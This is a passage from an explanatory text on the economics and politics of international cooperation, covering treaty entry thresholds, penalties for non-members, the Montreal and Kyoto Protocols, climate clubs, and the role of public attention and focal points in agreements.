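In the two-country example, unequal cuts without a payment give A a gain of 2.5 and B a gain of 0.5, so under the formula B refuses if k is above 0.25. Payments make agreement easier. If k is 1 for both countries, the range of payments that both accept shrinks from 3.5–8.5 to about 5.2–6.8, but both still accept a payment of 6, which splits the gains equally. Concern for relative gains is therefore most damaging when the parties cannot redistribute the benefits, as when one side gets a military advantage that money does not offset.

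Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are more than two important states. Suppose a deal gives A 3.5 and B 1.5, and B cares only about its position relative to the average of all other states. If A is the only other state, B falls behind by 2. If there are three more states and they gain nothing, the average gain among the other four is about 0.9, so B accepts because the deal moves it ahead. A competitor might also take the deal if B refuses.

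Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether states need to care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, each state wants only to do as well as possible itself. When war is worth fighting, a state that gains more from a deal can later use its advantage to attack, so its rival refuses the deal. The states can cooperate despite unequal gains if war would do too much damage to be worthwhile. The obstacle to cooperation is therefore the commitment problem described earlier.

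The evidence rarely distinguishes between these views. Japan's resentment of its smaller share under the Washington Naval Treaty looks like concern for relative gains, but a navy that might have to fight the United States also had practical reasons to want more ships. Hard bargaining is also ambiguous. Country B in the example could demand 6 instead of 4 because it fears A or because it wants more money. A better test would be a case where a state rejected a deal that would have benefited it, with no prospect of better terms. To identify such a case, historians would need good records of what the government privately expected.

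## Membership rules, entry thresholds and penalties for outsiders

Besides using payments to attract countries to a treaty, negotiators can make staying out less attractive by making the whole agreement depend on who joins or by penalising countries that don't. In the ten-country pollution example, each country gets 50 if all ten cooperate, but a country that leaves gets 81.5 because the other nine keep cutting pollution. Negotiators who want all ten to join need to remove that gain of 31.5.

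### All or nothing

A minimum participation clause could make the treaty void unless all ten countries join. A country that left would then end everyone's cuts and get 9.5 instead of 50. If governments believe the clause would be enforced, none of them leaves.

Lower thresholds lead to smaller total cuts. With a minimum of eight countries, total cuts are 66 instead of 100. Membership stops at eight because a ninth country's payoff would fall from 65.5 to 41.5 if it joined. Every country would prefer to be one of the two outsiders, so they may all wait for the others to sign. If countries choose the threshold before they know who will be left out, they do best to require all ten.

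The clause has the same weakness as any threat to stop cooperating when one country leaves. The other nine would do better to go ahead without the tenth, and they could sign a new treaty that lacks the clause. If they really could not go ahead, the last country to sign would have enormous bargaining power. The other nine would lose 364.5 between them if it refused, so it could demand nearly all of that in return for signing.

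### When nature sets the threshold

Some environmental dangers work like an all-or-nothing clause that nobody can renegotiate. Suppose ten countries will each lose 30 in a disaster unless they contribute a total of 150 units of effort, at a cost of 1 per unit. If each plans to contribute 15, none has reason to contribute less, because it would save at most 15 and lose 30. This is a stag hunt, so contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, but the countries can avert the disaster if each expects the others to contribute their share.

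Now suppose scientists know only that the danger point is between 140 and 160. The ten countries can be safe by contributing 16 each. A country that contributes one unit less saves 1 but raises the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points, an expected loss to it of 1.5, so the agreement still holds. If the range is 100 to 200, safety requires 20 each, and withholding a unit raises the risk by only 1 percentage point. The country's expected loss is then 0.3, so it withholds the unit, although the ten countries together lose 3. In this example, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the range is wider than 30 units.

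Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changes at such a dividing line. Previous experiments, including one of their own with groups of ten, had found that the vast majority of groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made no difference. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold, and that uncertainty generally made things worse.

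Better science about where a dangerous threshold lies helps cooperation only if it narrows the range a great deal. Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* describes an experiment in which some groups learned partway through that the threshold lay between 84 and 156 dollars, and others that it lay between 108 and 132. Only the narrower warning raised cooperation significantly. Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing one cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

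Negotiators can set an entry threshold at an exact number, unlike a climate tipping point, which they can't change. But governments may doubt that the others would really give up if too few joined to meet the threshold.

### Penalising outsiders

A penalty can work without anyone abandoning the treaty. If each member imposes a trade penalty of 3.5 on every outsider, a country that leaves the group of ten faces nine penalties totaling 31.5, which cancel its gain from leaving.

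Smaller penalties support smaller groups. A country that leaves a group of k gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, as the section on participation showed, and the k − 1 remaining members then penalise it. A penalty of p from each member removes the gain if

p ≥ (k − 3)/2,

so the largest stable group has 3 + 2p members.

| Penalty from each member | Stable membership | Total cuts | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff after penalties |
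|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

When the threat of penalties brings every country into an agreement, no country is penalized for staying out. The threat may also help with compliance. In Barrett's model, a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving also stops them from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is act as though it had left. This holds only if the other members notice the cheating.

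In the table, penalties cost the members nothing. Suppose instead that penalising the tenth country costs each of the other nine 1 a year. If that country soon comes back, each of them gains 8.5 a year, and the penalty is worthwhile. If it is going to stay out regardless, they would do better to drop the penalty, so its government may hold out in the expectation that they will.

Outsiders can also retaliate. Suppose the penalty is 4, and every outsider imposes the same penalty on every member.

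| Other countries already in the treaty | A country's payoff from staying out | Its payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | −26.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −10 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 23.5 | 26 |
| 9 | 45.5 | 50 |

The treaty now has a tipping point. A country wants to join if at least seven others have, is indifferent if six have, and wants to stay out if five or fewer have. A small group that starts a trade war with everybody else will fall apart, while a group of eight will attract the last two countries.

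An entry threshold is useful here even if nobody believes in all-or-nothing threats. If the treaty and its penalties take effect only once eight countries have joined, a government can sign without fear of ending up in a small group in conflict with the rest. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret the Montreal Protocol this way and see a similar design in the agreement against oil pollution at sea, which let coastal states close their ports to tankers that did not meet the new standard.

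### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. The protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later revisions required them to stop almost entirely by 1996.

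To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. In practice, both the United States and the European Community had to join. It took effect on 1 January 1989, by which time about thirty countries had ratified it.

From 1990, members could not import CFCs from outsiders, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The ban later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The protocol also included a threat to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as many electronics. Members eventually decided this was impractical. An outsider could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

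Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still refused to sign because they wanted help with the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years, rising to as much as $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

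One explanation for this success is that the United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries also complied. Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer far into the future, so the benefit figures are very uncertain. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would have been worth about six times its cost.

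Barrett's argument, described earlier, that industrial countries would have acted without the treaty explains American leadership better than it explains near-universal membership. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the European Community resisted deep cuts for much of the negotiations, and poorer countries had more urgent uses for their money. Much of the participation therefore still depended on the treaty.

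Others attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to cheap substitutes for CFCs, but the treaty helped create those substitutes. Most of them weren't on the market in 1987, when the treaty was signed, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had said that it would not develop them without regulation to create demand. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The replacements turned out to be cheaper than many people had expected, which made it easier to move from halving CFC use to ending it.

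The trade ban mattered most for countries that wanted to export. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the protocol's limits to protect its exports. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite research by Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify, as one would expect if the ban harmed outsiders more as membership grew. China and India joined soon after the fund appeared, but the export ban was also approaching, so their timing does not show whether the fund or the ban led them to join.

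The most plausible explanation is that countries joined for different reasons. The United States joined because it stood to benefit greatly, substitutes made deeper cuts acceptable to industry, and money and trade restrictions mattered more for countries that had no strong reason of their own to act. Members also lost little by imposing the trade ban, because they were giving up CFCs anyway.

The protocol now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires most high-income countries to cut them by 85% by 2036, and developing countries to cut them by 80 or 85% in the 2040s. The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 parties had ratified it by 2025, including China, India and the United States. Its ban on trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033,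 so most countries joined long before the penalty could affect them, although some may have joined because they expected it.

### Kyoto's entry rule

Under the Kyoto Protocol, high-income countries agreed to limit their emissions in 2008–2012 to 5% below the 1990 level (*Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, Issues in Science and Technology). The protocol had an entry threshold much like Montreal's. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

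The United States, with about 36% of those emissions, rejected the protocol in 2001. Countries with the remaining 64% could meet the threshold only if Russia, with about 17%, took part, which gave Russia bargaining power. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

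Kyoto's entry threshold assured ratifying countries that they would not be acting almost alone. It did nothing to deter the United States from staying out, since the country could let others meet the threshold and then benefit from their cuts. After the treaty took effect in 2005, outsiders could not stop it by staying out and faced no penalty for doing so. Barrett had pointed to this difference from the Montreal Protocol soon after the Kyoto conference, before the United States rejected the treaty.

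A trade penalty might not have saved the Kyoto Protocol. Fossil fuels were far more important to the world economy than CFCs and had no cheap replacement in the 1990s. To outweigh the cost of joining, a penalty would have had to restrict trade in much more than one family of chemicals.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes penalizing countries that stay outside a climate club. Members would each set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not need to match the carbon in each product.

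Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of fifteen regions that included estimates of their trade, emissions and costs. He ran it at four carbon prices and with tariffs from 0 to 10%, and each time looked for a club that no set of countries would want to join or leave. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Agreed price per tonne of CO₂ | Cut in emissions if all join | Participation |
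|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 regions at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 regions at 1%; all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 regions at 2%, with changing membership; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 regions at 9%, with changing membership; never all 15 |

The most ambitious club fails because a higher carbon price makes joining more expensive but leaves the tariff on outsiders unchanged. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does 25 dollars of damage worldwide, a large country that suffers a tenth of it would charge 2.50 dollars on its own and would have to raise that to 25 dollars to join. If the damage is 100 dollars, the country would have to raise its price from 10 dollars to 100, and the last emissions cuts are very expensive.

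Nordhaus gives an example for the United States, with a carbon price of 25 dollars and all other high-income countries in the club. Without a tariff, the United States is 8.2 billion dollars a year better off outside the club, but with a 4% tariff it is 44.1 billion better off inside. Much of the change comes from the 36.7 billion it gains by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. That gain disappears once every country has joined, although countries still fear facing tariffs.

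Small tariffs can benefit the country that imposes them, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. In the model, an extra American tariff of 1% on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1% and lowers China's by 0.018%. Members would therefore be willing to carry out a threat of tariffs, which distinguishes this penalty from most economic sanctions. But China would have the same reason to tax American goods.

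The model assumes that countries first amend trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because the fear of retaliation keeps tariffs down. Without the promise, members would bear real costs, and a club could fail even at a modest carbon price.

The club also raises questions of fairness. South Africa, which depends heavily on coal, joined in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union, and often lost out whether it joined or not. Nordhaus suggests exempting the poorest countries. He also warns of a serious danger to open trade, and presents the club as an extended example rather than a finished proposal. Karp and Sakamoto point out that his case for penalties relies on one of the simplest models of participation, and that in their own model large agreements can form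 without penalties.

### The European carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest thing to a real test of penalties for outsiders. Since 1 January 2026, importers have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. The charge is based on the price that European producers pay for emission permits, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government can therefore collect the revenue itself by pricing carbon.

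The charge is much narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. It resembles what he calls a carbon duty, which he expects to do little to increase participation because most emissions come from things countries don't export. Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which 5 million come from making steel for Europe. At 70 euros a tonne, the charge costs its exporters at most 350 million euros. The government can avoid that by pricing carbon in the steel industry, without pricing emissions from power stations or cars.

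The charge is also small so far, because the EU still gives its own producers most of their permits for free and reduces what importers pay to match. The free permits end in 2034. Importers do not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until 2027. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization the same year, and China and India have criticised it as protectionism. These reactions suggest that governments take the charge seriously, but as of 2026 it is too early to say whether it reduces emissions outside Europe or draws countries into anything like a club.

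### Linking trade and cooperation in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg's 2019 experiment allowed retaliation. Students played in groups of five for 25 rounds. Each round, a player could contribute to a common good, which cost that player a net 3 and gave each of the others 2. Players also received a fixed amount from free trade, worth either 12 or 4 in total.

After five rounds, groups could vote to link trade to contributions. If they did, contributors traded freely only with other contributors, and non-contributors only with each other. When trade was worth 12, linking made it worthwhile for a player to contribute if at least three of the other four did. When trade was worth 4, all four others had to contribute.

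In some groups a single vote was enough to link the issues, and nobody had to contribute afterwards. In others, linking worked like a treaty. It took effect only if enough players voted for it (three out of five when trade was worth 12, four when it was worth 4), and those who voted for it then had to contribute for five rounds. Each version had twenty groups.

| Value of trade | How groups decided | Groups that tried linking | What happened |
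|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | One vote, no commitment | 19 | 15 coordinated well, 4 failed |
| 12 | Treaty with a threshold of three | 19 | Almost all coordinated well |
| 4 | One vote, no commitment | 20 | Fewer than half coordinated well |
| 4 | Treaty with a threshold of four | 15 | All 15 coordinated well |

The treaty groups were slower to link the issues. When trade was worth 4, only eight of them did so at the first vote, compared with all twenty groups in the version where one vote was enough. But when groups linked too early and failed, they kept failing or gave up on linking in 15 of 18 cases. On average, the treaty groups earned more when trade was worth 4, and earnings did not differ significantly when it was worth 12.

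Commitment seems to have mattered more than voting. In another version, groups needed the same majority, but nobody had to contribute afterwards. These groups did no better than groups in which one vote was enough. This supports the idea that an entry threshold works by assuring countries that the others will act.

Some features of the experiment favored linkage. The players were identical, and the stakes were set so that linking could succeed. Players also received the full benefits of trade whenever they kept the issues separate, whereas a real government that threatens tariffs and then backs down may already have damaged its trade relations.

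### Starting small or starting with everyone

A few countries can agree more quickly than two hundred. But in the basic model, without penalties or payments, other countries have no reason to follow, and even several small groups acting at the same time fall far short of full cooperation.

A small group has better prospects if it contains the countries with the largest markets. Iverson (2024) studies a club with two tiers. Second-tier countries must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the average price in the first tier, or face tariffs. This gives first-tier countries an extra reason to raise their own price, since the others then have to raise theirs. In the model, a first tier of only the United States and the European Union is stable. Global emissions cuts are then four and a half times what they would be without cooperation, though still only a third of the efficient level.

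An agreement that starts with every country as a member doesn't have to attract outsiders, but the least willing country may then decide how much the agreement requires. The results can still be good. In laboratory experiments, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that groups often came close to the best possible result when every player had to take part in negotiating a lowest common denominator. When players could stay out of the coalition, the results were about as poor as the theory predicts. In diplomacy, however, no one can require a state to take part.

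The best initial membership therefore depends on what outsiders can do. Four powers were enough for the fur seal treaty because they controlled the herds, the hunting fleets and the main markets. A climate club that faces retaliation needs enough members at the start to be past its tipping point. Montreal's negotiators based their entry threshold on consumption as well as the number of countries, so the treaty could start with about thirty members and still cover most of the world's CFCs.

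## Salience: public attention and clear lines

Ministers have limited time, so an issue must be salient enough to displace others before governments will negotiate, even when an agreement would benefit them. Salience also affects whether anyone still cares when a member cheats ten years later. Once talks begin, negotiators need a rule to agree on, and some rules stand out much more than others.

### How a shock opens the way

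The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. They argued for years about inspections, which they needed because instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. In August 1962, the Western powers proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but the Soviet Union refused.

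Two months later, the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on much the same partial ban, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The terms had changed little, which suggests that the crisis made a difference. But both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, so they had less to lose by stopping. The Soviet Union's growing quarrel with China may have contributed too.

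The Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986 led to agreement even faster. The Soviet government announced it only on 28 April, after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

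These promises required little of governments, and the drafters could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already published on both subjects. Countries did not agree on a treaty on the safe operation of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

Shocks therefore seem to favour agreements that require little of governments or are nearly ready. Suppose attention to an accident halves every year. A treaty negotiated in six months would reach ministers with attention at 71% of its peak, while one that took four years would reach them at 6%. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, but scientists and diplomats had worked on the problem for much longer.

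### Why attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first, few people other than experts worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, and many people believe the country can solve the problem quickly if it tries. Enthusiasm weakens when they learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over the news. Attention eventually settles below its peak but usually above where it was before the alarm.

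Downs expected only some issues to follow this path, most likely those that hurt a minority, have causes that benefit many people, and no longer excite the public. He thought environmental concern would fade relatively slowly, because pollution is visible and affects nearly everyone.

The cycle is a problem for treaties because governments may sign while the public is enthusiastic and have to meet their obligations after it has lost interest. A successful treaty can even speed up this loss of interest. The 1963 ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been the main reason for public alarm about testing. The superpowers went on testing underground until the early 1990s, with much less public opposition.

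### How an agreement outlasts attention

Routine helps an agreement survive a loss of public interest. An inspectorate with a permanent staff and a yearly schedule can continue its visits without a minister ordering each one. If a government refuses to admit the inspectors, the refusal may bring the issue back into the news.

Domestic law can also help. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to criminalize the activities it bans, so police and courts can act against a company even when the public has forgotten the treaty. A government that wants to change course must first change the law, though that may be only a modest obstacle. In 2007 Canada's parliament passed an act requiring the government to plan how it would meet its Kyoto target, but emissions stayed far above the target and a later parliament repealed the act in 2012.

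Some people continue to care about a treaty because they benefit from it directly. In *Why Comply?*, Dai (2005) argues that an agreement creates winners and losers within each country, and that the winners can act as enforcers. In Dai's model, whether a government complies depends on how much electoral influence these groups have and how well they can tell what it is doing.

Suppose a treaty limits pollution that kills fish. Complying benefits 200,000 anglers and hurts 50,000 power-station workers, and everyone who knows whether the government is complying votes accordingly. All the workers know. If only 10% of the anglers know, the government gains 20,000 votes by complying and loses 50,000. Complying gains more votes than it loses once over 25% of the anglers know. If published monitoring data raises the share to 40%, the government gains 80,000 votes by complying, still loses 50,000, and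 so does better to comply.

In this example, information changes the government's behaviour even though no other country threatens to retaliate. Dai (2002) similarly argued that monitoring matters even in treaties without formal enforcement, because informal punishment can come from home as well as from abroad.

But the workers matter just as much to the result. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, discusses a working paper in which Stephen Chaudoin points out that groups that lose from compliance can mobilise too. If the power-station workers in the example had 100,000 relatives who voted with them, even perfectly informed anglers would do little more than offset their votes. A treaty is safest when it helps an organised group and its costs fall on people who are few, scattered or easy to compensate.

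### Does breaking a promise cost votes?

Voters with no personal stake in a treaty may still dislike a government that breaks its word. Political scientists call the resulting loss of support an audience cost.

In the repeated weapons game, a state kept its promise if its discount factor was at least 0.5. Suppose a government also suffers an audience cost, a loss of 1 at home, in the year it first breaks the agreement. Its immediate gain from cheating falls from 2 to 1, and the threshold drops to 0.33. A loss of 2 at home would remove the gain altogether. But the public has to find out about the cheating. If there is only an even chance that it will, a loss of 2 deters cheating no better than a certain loss of 1.

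Bearce and Cook (2015) trace this idea to Fearon's 1994 work on military crises and call the experimental evidence for it somewhat mixed. One difficulty is that voters may object to the policy rather than to the broken promise. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, separated the two in a randomised survey experiment on trade. People who already supported or opposed free trade reacted only mildly when they learned that their leader had broken a trade agreement. The inconsistency affected only those with no opinion on trade.

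This could make the total audience cost small. If a quarter of voters have no opinion and their approval falls by 20 percentage points, overall approval falls by only 5 points. These voters may also be the least likely to hear about the breach, since people without an opinion on an issue probably don't follow it closely.

Foreign criticism can make a breach harder to ignore. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. In their main experiment, run in 2018 with 2,884 participants, they varied what the government did next and whether many countries said that the United States should be ashamed of itself.

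| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from other countries, a government that had promised a 25% cut would have gained only 9 points in popularity by delivering all of it instead of a 5% cut. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, the gain rose to about 30 points.

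Criticism barely changed approval when the government did nothing, since few people approved of that to begin with. It lowered approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. A further experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, found that criticism lowered approval by 13 to 19 points, whether or not the critics were allies.

Governments can also reduce some of the damage through what they say. In a version with 1,160 participants, the government apologised and promised to do more, which reduced the loss from 22 points to 8. In another version, read by 1,214 people, the government was defiant, and the loss fell only to 16. An apology is easy to make, and the experiment could not show how long the public would keep accepting it.

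These results are probably near the upper limit of what criticism can do in the United States. Every participant in the criticised groups read about the criticism, while many real voters would miss it. Participants also judged a policy, and Tingley and Tomz acknowledge that approval of a politician might have changed less. Because the government made the pledge in every version, the low approval of inaction could reflect support for climate action rather than anger about a broken promise. A companion paper, *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019), found much higher support for emission controls in scenarios where the United States had joined Paris than in those where it had not. A promise can therefore change opinion, although a government that breaks it may lose little support until somebody complains.

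### Why "none" is easier than "some"

The participants who approved of a 5% cut knew that the pledge was 25%, so a precise number did not by itself make them treat a shortfall as a breach. Breaches of some limits are harder to overlook. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points let people coordinate without communicating. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

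Schelling applied the same reasoning to limits in war. Two armies that agree to use some poison gas have to settle how much, where and against whom, and either side can argue for slightly different terms. Agreeing to use none avoids these questions. Under a total ban, one gas shell is enough to show that the enemy has crossed the line, whereas a general who counts 110 shells under a monthly limit of 100 may have miscounted, or may suspect that the enemy is testing him.

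In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had poison gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, though Germany did use gas to murder civilians in extermination camps. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of gas in war, but many countries had reserved the right to retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against enemies that could not respond in kind. Fear of retaliation therefore seems to have been essential, though the clear line helped each side know what would provoke it.

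Even a clear line does not hold when states gain too much by breaking it. A 1936 protocol forbade submarines from sinking merchant ships without first taking the crews to safety. The rule was simple, but a submarine that surfaced to obey it became an easy target. Germany soon abandoned the rule, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

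Nuclear testing allows a closer comparison between a limit of "none" and a limit of "some". The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and its three original parties stopped them. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to an explosive power of 150 kilotons. American estimates of Soviet tests could be wrong by about a factor of two, so a test estimated at 200 kilotons might have been 100 or 400. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the Soviets were complying. The agreement took effect only in 1990, after the two sides had settled on better ways to measure tests.

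A limit of zero works well for acts that are easy to notice, such as a gas attack or an atmospheric explosion. It is riskier for things that a country can hide, such as warheads. The advantage of zero is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

Even a complete ban needs a definition of what is banned. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it, but many other governments disagreed.

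### When the obvious rule favours one side

Unlike Schelling's strangers in New York, who did not care where they met, states usually care which rule they adopt, because it decides who gives up more. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much such preferences matter. They asked participants to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower and a less famous Chicago skyscraper without talking to their partner, a student at the University of Chicago. Participants would earn money only if both chose the same building.

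When both players would earn the same amount for meeting at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two people picked at random from that group would have met 82% of the time. When one player would instead get $101 and the other $100, depending on where they met, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If players in both roles chose it at that rate, they would meet 52% of the time, barely more often than if they tossed coins. The one-dollar difference would thus make them much more likely to miss out on at least $100 each.

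Crawford and colleagues suggest that players reason a few steps ahead, and that some reason further than others. If each expects the other to go for the extra dollar, both give way and they fail to coordinate. They also fail if each expects the other to give way, because both then go for the extra dollar. When the payments are equal, neither has to give way, and players can ask which choice would suit the pair.

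Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes, which made failure to coordinate more expensive, improved coordination when the players' payoffs were symmetric but made no difference when payoffs were asymmetric.

However, conflict over which outcome to choose, rather than inequality itself, seems to make coordination harder. Suppose A would get 6 and B would get 4 under either of two rules. Neither player has a reason to prefer one rule over the other. They would have a conflict if the second rule instead gave 4 to A and 6 to B. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate inequality from conflict of interest, which found that inequality did not stop players from coordinating on a label that stood out.

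Unlike the players, negotiators can talk to each other, so real talks should involve fewer simple misunderstandings. But talking also lets each side argue for whichever obvious rule suits it. Suppose two countries want to cut their combined emissions from 1,500 to 1,200 million tonnes.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | 250 million |
| Emissions now (million tonnes) | 1,000 | 500 |
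| Limit if both cut by the same percentage | 800 | 400 |
| Limit if everyone may emit the same amount | 200 | 1,000 |

Both rules are simple, and each has an obvious claim to fairness. But they favour different countries, so neither is a focal point for the pair. The countries could still choose one and compensate the country that loses out, but then they have to bargain over the payments, for which there may be no obvious amount.

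### When one side cares more

Public attention to an issue often differs between countries too. A government under pressure from an alarmed public wants a deal sooner, so it is likely to concede more in a standoff like the one in Fearon's bargaining model.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to country A, whose voters have just lived through a disaster, and 4 to country B. If they split the gains equally, A pays B 3 a year and each ends up with 7. Five years later, A's voters are less concerned and the agreement is worth only 2 a year to its government, so A leaves rather than keep paying 3. B loses the whole agreement because it negotiated a high payment when A's voters were most alarmed. It might have done better to accept 1 a year, which A would still have had reason to pay.

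Unequal attention also affects enforcement. If penalising a cheat lowers each member's payoff by 1.5, and a return to compliance would raise one member's payoff by 5 and each of the others' by 1, only the first member has reason to act. The treaty then depends on that country staying interested and having some means of pressure.

Public attention can fail to sustain an agreement when a government loses its means of pressure, as happened with whaling. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, which exempted it under the commission's rules. American conservation groups cared intensely about whales, and US law allowed the government to restrict the fishing rights of countries that undermined the commission. Japan had large fishing fleets in American waters and agreed to withdraw its objection.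 By the end of the 1980s, the United States had largely reserved those waters for its own fleet. The American public still cared about whales, but its government had little fishing access left to withhold, which had been its best means of pressure. Japan continued to hunt whales under an exemption for research, and left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

### Measuring salience before the agreement

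Explanations based on salience can easily become circular. A historian who sees a treaty may conclude that the issue was salient, and a theorist who sees armies respect a line may call it a focal point. Salience can explain the treaty or the restraint only if there is other evidence that the issue or the line was salient.

Anyone who studies only shocks that led to treaties, such as Chernobyl, will overestimate how often shocks produce them. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident also drew enormous attention worldwide. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to cover improvements to existing reactors, but the members could not agree and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015.

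Researchers could measure salience from news coverage, time spent on the issue in parliament, or polls that ask people to name the most important problem facing their country. They would have to measure it before the talks began, and include shocks that led to no agreement. They would also need to separate attention from the other effects of a shock, since an accident can reveal new information about a danger as well as draw attention to it.

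The skyscraper experiment suggests a way to test how salient a rule is. Its equal-payment version measures how much a choice stands out when nobody gains by preferring it. Researchers could describe a dispute to people who don't know how it ended, list the possible limits, and pay them for picking the one that most others pick. If rules that score high on this test last longer than others that are equally burdensome to keep and equally easy to verify, salience would explain something about durability that can't be learned from the treaty alone.

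## Duration, escape clauses and withdrawal

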